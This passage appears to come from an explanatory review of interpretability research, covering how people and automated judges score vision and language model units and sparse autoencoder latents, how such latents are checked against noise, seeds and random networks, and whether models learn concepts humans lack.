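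Three years later, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task to test whether larger models have units that are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because larger networks should have less need for superposition, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. They collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. The models, all small by today's standards, had between 7 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. When people had photographs as references, their accuracy was around 80 percent for all nine models, and neither larger models nor larger training sets improved it. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

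The same researchers also made the task harder. In the standard version, people choose between two photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation range. When the researchers instead took the more active photograph from around the 99th percentile, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to 50 percent. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group of images at the top, so the researchers argue that the harder photographs should still show the same behaviour. People had apparently learned to recognise little beyond the unit's most extreme examples.

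### Passing without understanding the unit

People may score well above 50 percent without recognising anything about what activates a unit. If the least activating reference images all show corn, and one of the two photographs also shows corn, a participant can infer that the answer is the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by repeating the task for two of the nine models, the networks ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. It replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These images provide almost no information about the unit, yet participants still scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 study, 83 percent to 80, but ViT-B/32 scored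 further above its new baseline.

People can match images that activate a unit similarly more often than chance, even when the network is untrained. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) showed people a cluster of 24 images that all strongly activate a unit, or all weakly activate it, and asked which of two other clusters matched. Accuracy was 96 percent for a network trained on about a million labelled pictures, 87 percent for one that had learned from the statistics of 10,000 unlabelled pictures, and 68 percent for an untrained version of the second network. As with the randomised version of the infant model, simple properties such as colour may be enough to match the clusters, since people can see that a group of pictures is mostly blue. The untrained network's 68 percent is therefore a better baseline for the 87 percent than the 50 percent expected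 by chance.

### Pointing to the pattern

Colin and colleagues designed a task that participants cannot solve by ruling out a wrong answer. A participant studies nine photographs that strongly activate a latent, heat maps of the regions responsible, and a synthetic image. The participant then clicks where the latent should be most active in a new photograph, still without having to name anything.

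The score depends on the heat map of the new photograph. Let $p$ be the share of its pixels with a value no higher than the one at the click, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for the map's average value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu, \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If 70 percent of the pixels are at or below the average, a click at the 94th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24/0.30 = 0.9. A click at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, whether the latent's activity is concentrated in one spot or spread across the picture.

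In a separate task, other participants described the latent in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well the words match the parts of the pictures that activate the latent, as measured by CLIP. Unrelated words and pictures score about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same latent are.

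The researchers compared six models. Two were supervised models, trained to classify labelled pictures, and four were foundation models, trained on broad data so that they can be adapted to many tasks. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and chose the latents that mattered most for classifying a fixed set of 559 pictures, which gave about 500 to 1,300 latents per model. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had 13,400 responses from 377 participants. The table gives the clicking scores out of 100.

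| Model | Training | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation, images only | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation, images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation, images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
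| SigLIP | Foundation, images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of matching size, on clicking, plausibility and agreement. People felt most confident about DINOv2's latents, although its clicking and agreement scores were the lowest of the six models. Feeling that you understand a unit is evidently a poor guide to whether you can predict what it responds to.

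Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may owe some of their ability to "superhuman" features, which work well for the task but are hard for people to understand. Such features would be close to alien concepts. But the typical latent in every model still scored well above 50, and there is a more ordinary explanation for the gap. Models whose latents were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher on both clicking (rank correlation 0.91) and plausibility (0.99). When a latent responds to most of a picture, people have few clues to what the pictures share, even if the latent represents something as familiar as indoor lighting.

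With only six models, these correlations can't separate one cause from another. The small sample also weakens the conclusion that a model's ability is unrelated to how interpretable it is. Clicking scores and ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of −0.48, which is not statistically significant for six models but is not good evidence that the two are unrelated.

The two tasks ranked the models similarly, but a single latent can score well on one and poorly on the other. Colin and colleagues show examples of latents that people could locate but not describe accurately. These cases are the most relevant to label-free description, since people could predict the latent's activity from its examples without being able to put the pattern into words. However, a plausibility score may also be low because CLIP doesn't connect a good description with the right part of a picture.

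### Replacing the human judges

Testing every unit in a model with people would be very expensive, so Klindt and colleagues replaced the participants in the two-choice task with a program that chooses the photograph most similar to the strongly activating references. Its answers agreed reasonably well with people's for early layers, where units tend to respond to simple patterns, but not for later ones.

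The following year, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, improved on this with a similarity measure called DreamSim, which its developers had tuned to match human judgements. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the two photographs to choose between. If $s(q, E)$ is the average similarity of a photograph to a set of references, then

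$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-),$$

and the estimated probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)}}.$$

If $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating references and 0.30 to the others, $\Delta_+$ is 0.30. If the values for $q^-$ are 0.35 and 0.45, $\Delta_-$ is −0.10. The difference between $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$ is then 0.40, and if $\alpha$ were 5, the probability would be 0.88. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this probability over 20 such choices. The researchers fitted only the constant $\alpha$ to human responses on the task.

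For individual units, the score correlated with human accuracy at 0.80. The highest correlation any score could achieve is about 0.82, because each unit's human accuracy is estimated from only about 30 responses. The researchers also used the score to predict which untested units in two networks people would find easiest and hardest, and a new experiment with 236 participants confirmed the predictions.

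They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. During training, a single network's average score jumped in the first pass through the data, then declined as its accuracy improved. The researchers hypothesise that the network first learns simple detectors for things like colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to work out.

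That pattern is compatible with alien concepts appearing as models improve, but the score could not identify one. It estimates what people would find similar, so it will be low for any pattern that people don't see. It also shares a weakness with the human task, because it rises when $q^-$ closely resembles the weakly activating references, even if the strongly activating ones have nothing in common. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that designers who optimise for the score could produce models that score well but remain hard for people to understand.

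### Finding the intruder in text

Paulo and Belrose used a different test for language models, based on an older one in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. The judge sees five short texts, each 32 tokens long. Four activate the latent, and the tokens that do so are highlighted. The fifth activates other latents but not this one, and a similar number of its tokens are highlighted at random. The judge has to pick out the fifth text, and would be right 20 percent of the time by guessing.

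For each trial, Paulo and Belrose divided the latent's activations into ten ranges, from weakest to strongest. They took all four activating texts from the same range, so the test covers weak activations as well as the top-activating examples. The latents came from sparse autoencoders trained on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. The researchers acted as the human judges and tested 56 latents, usually with 10 to 20 trials each.

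Their accuracy averaged 65 percent overall and 78 percent in the highest activation ranges. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the latents and below 30 percent on only one in seven (about eight latents). Paulo and Belrose conclude that seeing other activating examples is often enough, without a verbal explanation, to tell whether a text will activate a latent.

The individual scores are rough because each comes from 15 trials. If people's true accuracy on a latent is 65 percent, they will often score anywhere from 53 to 77 percent. When people are only guessing, they will score above 30 percent about one time in six.

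The researchers also gave the test to language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, so the model and the humans largely agreed about which latents were easy. On a smaller set of 40 latents, the two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other. The choice of model matters, since the smallest one they tried, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged only 27 percent.

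Paulo and Belrose also scored the same latents with two methods based on written explanations. In the first, a model judges whether a text contains anything that fits the explanation. In the second, it judges whether a highlighted token fits. The scores correlated with human accuracy on the intruder test at 0.50 and 0.69, respectively. Some latents may therefore be easier to recognise than to explain, although the methods also involve different tasks.

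In another variation, all five texts activated the latent, but one, the intruder, came from a different activation range. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 percent of the time when it came from the weakest range and the other four texts came from the strongest. Finding it would be almost impossible if each latent were a simple on-off switch for one thing. In the reverse case, the model was right only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. One strong example among four weak ones may look like the clearest case of whatever they share, and so the least likely intruder. What people learn from a latent's strongest examples may not apply to its weaker ones.

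### Comparing the examples by computer

The intruder test needs a capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also tried a cheaper method. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. If a latent responds to something consistent, a new activating text should be closer to the other activating texts than to texts that don't activate it. For a new activating text with vector $\mathbf{q}_+$, the comparison is

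$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\mathbf{q}_+, \mathbf{e}_i^+) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\mathbf{q}_+, \mathbf{e}_i^-)\right),$$

where the $\mathbf{e}_i^+$ are the vectors of $n$ activating texts and the $\mathbf{e}_i^-$ those of $n$ others. If the average cosines are 0.5 and 0.3, the result is 0.2. The same calculation with the two sets swapped gives $\Delta_-$ for a new text that doesn't activate the latent. The final score measures how well these values separate the two kinds of text, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

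The method is fast, but its scores correlated only 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder test, compared with 0.84 for Claude's scores. It was also close to chance at distinguishing one activation range from another, except for the strongest range, where it scored between 0.64 and 0.70.

Paulo and Belrose think the main problem is that the embedding model represents the text as a whole and gives little weight to the tokens that activate the latent. Suppose a latent responds to the word "but". A person who sees "but" highlighted in texts about football, cooking and tax spots the pattern immediately. The embedding model represents the texts as three unrelated subjects, and it has probably never learned what the highlighting marks mean. The one they used is also very small, with 22 million parameters.

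### What a judge has recognised

A high score on the intruder test shows that the judge found some difference between the intruder and the other texts, but that difference may be only part of what the latent responds to. If a latent responds to sarcastic legal disclaimers in French, and the intruder is in English, a judge can pick out the intruder by its language without noticing that the other texts are sarcastic or that they are legal disclaimers.

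Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, found a clear case of this in a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so each "text" was a stretch of the chain with some amino acids highlighted. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, 17 of the 141 latents passed by scoring at least 50 percent. The researchers then tried a simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted. Over 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3 percent of the time and Claude 34.3 percent. Of the 17 latents that passed with Claude, 16 also passed with the rule.

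Claude could therefore have passed the test on most of these latents just by noticing that the same amino acid kept appearing. The repeated amino acid is a real pattern, but some of the latents responded to it only in particular places. One responded to histidine, but in proteins containing a known three-letter motif, it responded only to the histidine within that motif. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders with the same amino acid highlighted, so that the judge has to recognise the context. In the French example, the intruder would be a sincere legal disclaimer in French.

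### Patterns that models can follow and people cannot

Comparing human and model judges could help find alien concepts. If a latent responds to a pattern that language models can recognise but people can't, a model should find the intruder more often than people do. In the experiment with 56 latents, people usually scored higher. Paulo and Belrose call this good news, because it suggests that the models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people miss.

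This result is only weak evidence that alien concepts are absent. If 1 percent of latents represented alien concepts, a random sample of 56 would have a 57 percent chance of containing none. SmolLM2 also has only 135 million parameters, which is tiny compared with current models, so it is an unlikely place to find alien concepts if they come from abilities that people lack.

A more basic difficulty is that the model judges learned from human writing, so they may look for the same kinds of similarity as people and miss the same things. One language model may use a pattern internally that another can't spot in five short texts. The judge sees the same highlighted words as a person and has no access to the activations behind them. If neither kind of judge can see the pattern, both will score about 20 percent, and the comparison will show no difference.

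The conditions also favoured the human judges. They saw several trials for each latent and could remember earlier ones, while the models had no memory of previous trials. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the trials to reduce this advantage but could not remove it. The judges were also researchers who study latents for a living. The claim that people usually scored higher allows for exceptions, and a few alien concepts would appear as such exceptions. With so few human trials per latent, only a very large difference would be distinguishable from noise.

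Even if a model scored higher than people, that alone would be weak evidence of an alien concept. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model might beat people on the same latents by reading more carefully or by knowing things the human judges don't. For example, a latent that responds to a Finnish case ending could look meaningless to an English speaker but be obvious to a language model or a Finnish speaker. A convincing result would need a latent on which models succeed and people repeatedly fail, even after practice and with good knowledge of the subject.

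### What a low score leaves open

The roughly eight latents on which people scored below 30 percent are the obvious candidates for something unfamiliar, but a flaw in the test may also explain the low scores. When Jedryszek and Crook limited Claude's answers to 16 tokens, it scored 17 percent on 20 amino-acid controls with known answers, slightly worse than guessing. With 512 tokens, it scored 97 percent on the same controls. Without the controls, they could have concluded that the latents were meaningless when Claude had too few tokens to work out its answers.

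A judge can also fail to recognise a familiar concept. Another of the protein latents scored 42 percent, below the pass mark. Yet the histidines and cysteines that activated it were at least six times as likely to be known zinc-binding sites as histidines and cysteines in general. Biochemists have studied such sites for decades. Jedryszek and Crook could make the connection because a database already listed these sites, but no such database exists for a concept that nobody has.

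When people and models both score near 20 percent, the score could mean that the latent is noise, a mixture of unrelated things, a familiar concept that five short examples don't make clear, or a concept that neither the people nor the models have.

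## How can an unnamed concept be told from noise or a fault of the method?

### Four explanations

A unit that nobody can name may be noise, a mixture or fragment of ordinary concepts, a human concept the labeller did not know, or an alien concept. Noise here means a direction that the autoencoder's training happened to produce but the model does not use.

Researchers can check whether the unit turns up again when they repeat the analysis, whether changing it has a specific effect on the model, and whether a wider search finds a good description. Roughly, the explanations predict these results:

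| Explanation | Turns up again | Specific effect when changed | Wider search finds a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rarely | No | No |
| Mixture or fragment | Sometimes | Often, but it varies with context | Yes, for the parts |
| Unfamiliar human concept | Usually | Usually | Yes |
| Alien concept | Usually | Usually | No |

An unfamiliar human concept and an alien concept look the same until somebody finds a description, however carefully researchers measure the model.

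### Retraining the autoencoder

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If a latent reflects something real in the model, an autoencoder trained with another seed should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in another to maximize the pairs' average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

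Two autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their latents. A larger pair trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the latents in each one had no match in any of the other eight.

Shared latents had better verbal explanations on average, but many unshared ones had good explanations too. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting which texts would activate it, yet the latent paired with it in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated, with an alignment of 0.10. Evidently, one autoencoder can learn a clear pattern that another doesn't, so a latent that appears in only one autoencoder is not necessarily noise.

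Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent reappeared across runs. The average was about 75 percent, higher than in earlier experiments, which used larger autoencoders and a stricter matching rule. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5 percent of runs, were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or pieces of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their automatic explanations, compared with 11 percent for stable latents. Removing unstable latents also changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many.

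Unstable latents may not be noise, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that those from different runs lie in much the same region of activation space. Suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The highest cosine between the two sets is 0.67, so no latent passes the 0.7 threshold, but both sets span the same three-dimensional space. The model may well use that space, with the seed alone determining which three directions an autoencoder learns within it. In that case, nobody can name the individual latents because none has a distinct meaning, and researchers should study the space as a whole.

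Rare concepts are the most likely to fail this test. Paulo and Belrose found that the least often active latents tended to be those that no other autoencoder shared. An experiment with artificial data suggests why. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71 percent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. If a model uses an alien concept only in a few specialised texts, an autoencoder could easily miss it, or one could find it and others miss it.

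The result also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights. The share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But most latents died. At one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of recurring latents rose less sharply, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a more suitable number of latents. They also sampled 300 of the survivors and could not get a valid automatic explanation for 115 of them, whereas all 300 latents from the unpenalised autoencoder received one. These 115 would be interesting candidates for unnamed concepts if they also recurred across seeds, but Jedryszek and Crook regard them as only weakly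 structured.

### Matching units across models

Finding a unit in a second model is stronger evidence than finding it in a second autoencoder, because it suggests that the unit is not an accident of how one model was trained. Researchers can look for a match by running the same inputs through both models and comparing the activation patterns. They cannot compare directions directly, because the neurons of one model do not correspond to those of another.

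A match may still have an uninteresting cause. Models often learn from much the same text, and any regularity in that text can produce similar units. Starting autoencoders from the same random seed can also create matches. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the company's public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably contributed to the matches another team had found between the layers of Gemma models.

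A match between two models helps to rule out noise, but it does not show whether people could understand the unit, so it cannot distinguish an alien concept from a familiar one. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could independently arrive at the same distinction even if it has no adequate human description.

### Mixtures and fragments

A unit that responds to two unrelated things is fairly easy to spot, because its examples fall into separate groups. A unit that captures only a fragment of a concept is harder to spot. Paulo and Belrose describe feature absorption, in which a latent for words starting with "L" might stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific latent for "lion" activates instead. Someone who saw only the first latent would find a pattern with gaps they couldn't explain.

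Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, looked for similar gaps by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active in "yellow shovel", and some latents for yellow should also become active. In simulations with known concepts, sufficiently large autoencoders behaved roughly this way. In real language models, adding adjectives switched off some of the noun's latents, and the changes in the set of active latents did not match people's judgements of how much the meaning had changed. A latent that responds to shovels only when certain adjectives are absent could look very strange when examined on its own.

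Researchers can test whether an unnamed latent is a mixture of concepts by training autoencoders of several sizes. A latent in a small autoencoder often corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. If those have clear names, the original latent was probably a mixture. An unnamed latent may also be only part of a concept. If it is active whenever a familiar latent is unexpectedly inactive, the two are probably pieces of the same concept.

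Bolik and colleagues also compared sets of active latents with people's judgements about categories, such as which birds are most typical. The overlap between sets followed the model's own measure of similarity more closely than it followed human judgements, and barely correlated with how typical people found each item. A model can therefore group familiar things in an unfamiliar way, and a latent that reflects part of this grouping may be hard to name even if it responds only to familiar things.

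### Random networks as a baseline

A unit can recur and have a clear pattern even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on these random networks and used a language model to explain the latents. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the explanations scored about as well as those for the trained models.

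The likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure. If the word "river" always enters a network as the same list of numbers, even random weights will turn it into a recognisable pattern, and an autoencoder can learn a latent for it. When Heap and colleagues instead gave a word a new random list each time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

The latents of the random networks did differ from those of trained models in one respect, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this spread using entropy. A latent that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The average entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as the latents became less tied to particular words, but stayed low in random networks.

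Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder. They gave each latent a random direction and kept its cosine with that direction at 0.8 or above during training. The latents scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. This is weaker evidence against autoencoders than it seems, because a cosine of 0.8 still leaves 36 percent of the direction's squared length free to change. When they fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

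Whether a unit has a clear label is poor evidence of whether it matters to a model. To test an unnamed unit, researchers can compare it with units in a copy of the model whose weights are random. If the copy has a unit with almost the same activation pattern, the pattern comes from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

### Dense latents

Researchers have already had to decide whether "dense" latents are real. Most latents are active on a small fraction of tokens, but dense ones are active on 10 to 50 percent. To a person, the passages that activate a dense latent look like an assortment of ordinary text. Many researchers suspected that these latents were a fault of the method, and some designed penalties to get rid of them.

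Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training the autoencoder. They took the activations of one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, removed the part that the dense latents represent, and trained a new autoencoder on the rest. If dense latents were a by-product of training, they should have come back, but almost none did. They did come back in a control test that instead removed the part represented by an equal number of ordinary latents, so something in the model's activations was producing them.

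Researchers then worked out what some of the dense latents do. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph. Others make the model more likely to choose a next token that begins with a particular letter. Describing these functions requires no new human concept, but they would not be obvious from a list of top-activating examples.

One group of latents had especially uninformative examples. These latents lie along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Sun and colleagues removed several of them one at a time and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model gives one token most of the probability and high when it spreads probability over many. Some removals changed the entropy much more than removing any of 50 randomly chosen latents typically did. The effect shrank when the researchers froze a step that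 rescales the activations. This suggests that a larger value along one of these directions makes the rescaling step shrink everything else, so the predictions become less certain. The researchers discovered that these latents help to set the model's confidence by experimenting on them, since reading the examples had not helped.

Another group of latents seems to represent whatever the current text is about. In one document, a pair of these latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model with these pairs and had a language model judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. The judge found the answer unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same document, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other documents. An intruder test would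 probably make these latents look like noise, because its examples come from different texts.

Sun and colleagues left more than half of the dense latents unexplained, and they think some may be noisy mixtures. But all the latents they did explain had ordinary descriptions.

### Changing the unit

A unit can track something perfectly without affecting what the model does. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on artificial languages with known rules. In one of these, an arithmetic language, each operator comes before the expressions it applies to. For example, if an operator that takes two expressions is followed by a single digit, the sequence needs one more expression to be complete. They found a latent that was active exactly when one more expression was needed.

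If the model relied on this latent, setting it to a high value should have made the model write one more expression and stop. Menon and colleagues tested this on four unfinished sequences, which needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions. They set the latent to its maximum, to zero, and to the negative of its maximum. In every case, the model wrote exactly the number of expressions needed. A latent for adjectives in a simplified form of English had equally little effect.

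The models produced valid sequences more than 99 percent of the time, so the arithmetic model must have kept count somehow. Perhaps later layers read the count from another direction, or several latents carried it and changing one was not enough. A failed intervention therefore shows that a latent is not decisive on its own, but not that the model makes no use of what the latent tracks. Menon and colleagues also found that adding a causal term to the autoencoder's training produced latents with predictable effects, but only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. These were tiny models with two layers, and the results may not hold for larger ones.

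The opposite mistake is to attribute an effect to a unit when it isn't specific to that unit. Adding a large vector to a model's activations will disrupt its output whatever the vector's direction. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the intervention with random vectors of the same size and checking that the text remains fluent. Other latents make a fairer comparison than random directions, which may lie mostly where the model's activations hardly vary. The size of the change matters too. If a unit normally ranges from 4 to 6, setting it to 0 does more than remove it, because it puts the model in a state it never otherwise enters. It is better to use a value that the unit often takes on comparable inputs.

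Even with these precautions, success on a standard causal test is weak evidence that any individual latent is meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues used a test in which an edit has to make a model treat Paris as a city in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. A training procedure selects a set of latents, and the edit copies their values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Autoencoders with nearly fixed random directions scored 0.73, while normal ones scored 0.72. The procedure has tens of thousands of latents to choose from, so it can apparently find a combination that works whether or not any one latent means much.

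Steering a single latent has the reverse problem, since it often fails even when the latent has a name. Jedryszek and Crook steered latents from a standard autoencoder and asked a language model whether the output had moved towards the concept in the label. It had in 6.3 percent of attempts, and in 13 percent with the weight penalty. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026) found that steering in Llama 3.1 depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. A researcher could therefore miss a real effect by trying only one setting, or find an effect by chance after trying many.

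Exploring on one set of data and testing on another helps rule out chance findings. Suppose a researcher tries 1,000 latents and measures 20 outcomes for each, such as the length of a reply or the number of questions in it. If none of the latents has a real effect, about 1,000 of the 20,000 combinations will pass a test that lets through 5 percent by chance. Repeating the test on new data will leave about 50 of those, so the researcher also needs a stricter threshold or a much shorter list of predictions fixed before the second test.

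### The xeno-interpretability protocol

Pierucci and colleagues combine these checks into a proposed protocol for finding alien concepts. Researchers must be able to identify a candidate repeatedly across a defined set of contexts, changing it must have a reproducible effect, and the available methods of description must give only a weak or unstable account of it.

The second condition compares what happens when researchers set the unit to different values. If $Z$ is the unit's value and $Y$ is an outcome that they can measure, the unit has an effect when

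$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z)).$$

The "do" means the researchers set the value themselves. Without it, the formula would only compare inputs on which the unit happened to be high or low, and the arithmetic latent would have passed. The outcome does not have to make sense to people. One of the paper's examples is whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a".

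The protocol weighs the results by comparing $H_0$, the hypothesis that context and general disruption explain all the changes, with $H_1$, the hypothesis that the unit also has an effect of its own. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under $H_1$ divided by its probability under $H_0$. If these probabilities are 0.06 and 0.01, the factor is 6, which supports $H_1$. Researchers have to fix both hypotheses and the assumptions behind them before looking at the results.

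The third condition is the weak point, because it depends on the people and models doing the describing as much as on the unit. Some of Gemma's dense latents adjust its confidence. Before anyone worked that out, those latents would have been good candidates for unnamed concepts, because they were persistent, had measurable effects, and had examples that didn't help anyone name them. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a unit with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. They also treat it as a sign of an unnamed concept if the suggested labels keep changing while the unit's behaviour stays the same. But the labels would also keep changing for the latents that follow the current topic, and one English sentence describes those fairly well.

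Even when a search identifies most human concepts, most of the units left unnamed may still represent human concepts. Suppose that 1,000 units pass the first two conditions, and that 990 of them represent human concepts and 10 represent alien ones. If the search identifies 95 percent of the human concepts, about 50 remain unnamed alongside the 10 alien ones, so only one unnamed unit in six is alien. If it identifies 99 percent, the proportion rises to one in two. Nobody knows the true numbers, but researchers can estimate how good their search is by including units whose meaning is known but obscure, such as those for zinc-binding sites in the protein model, and counting how many the judges identify. They should also report who looked, what examples they saw, and how accurate a description had to be to count.

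### One unit through all the tests

Suppose researchers find a latent, number 8812, in a large language model. Its top-activating examples include a lease, a recipe, the rules of a board game and comments in a computer program. On the intruder test, people score 24 percent and a language model scores 22 percent, both barely better than guessing.

The researchers train 20 more autoencoders with different seeds, and 18 of them contain a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to latent 8812. Latent 8812 is active on hundreds of different tokens, and a copy of the model with random weights has nothing like it. These results make noise unlikely. Autoencoders four times as large still have a single matching latent rather than separate ones for leases and recipes, and no familiar latent has gaps that it would fill, so a mixture or fragment also seems unlikely.

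Next, they replace latent 8812's value with one typical of similar texts and look for changes in the model's behaviour. On the first set of data, the clearest change is that the model reverses some of its yes-or-no answers about what a text permits. They choose this as the only outcome for the second test and collect 1,000 new texts that activate the latent. Replacing the latent's value reverses 14 percent of the answers. Changing each of 100 other latents by the same amount reverses between 2 and 5 percent, and the replies remain fluent in all cases. If latent 8812 were no different from the others, it would have a 1 in 101 chance of having the largest effect.

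The describing model produces the label "conditional language in rules", but this predicts the latent's activity poorly, since most conditional sentences do not activate the latent. The researchers then collect near misses and show them, alongside the top examples, to a linguist, a programmer and a philosopher. The linguist and the programmer cannot improve on the label. The philosopher, who works on how people reason with exceptions, recognises what argumentation theorists call reinstatement, in which something cancels an exception to a rule and the rule applies again. For example, a lease might ban pets except for cats, but withdraw the exception for tenants on the ground floor. Using this description, the philosopher correctly predicts for 92 of 100 new texts whether the latent will be active. The description also explains the reversed answers, because a model that misses the cancellation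 will answer that a ground-floor tenant may keep a cat.

Latent 8812 therefore represents a human concept that the labeller did not know. If the researchers had consulted only the linguist and the programmer, the latent would have met all three of the protocol's conditions.

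## Is there good reason to expect concepts that humans lack?

An unnamed unit that passes every test is more likely to represent an alien concept if such concepts are common. Nobody knows how common they are, so researchers rely on general arguments about what networks tend to learn. Some of these arguments are mathematical, and others start from cases where a network seems to use something that people don't. There are also reasons to expect models and people to arrive at much the same concepts.

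### More sets than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues start with a counting argument. A description in English, mathematics or computer code is a finite string of symbols, so a single endless list can hold every description, starting with those of one symbol, then those of two, and so on. They treat the network's possible internal states as an infinite set. Any yes-or-no distinction between states, such as whether a refusal direction is active, picks out a subset of them. An infinite set has more subsets than any list can hold, so some distinctions have no description.

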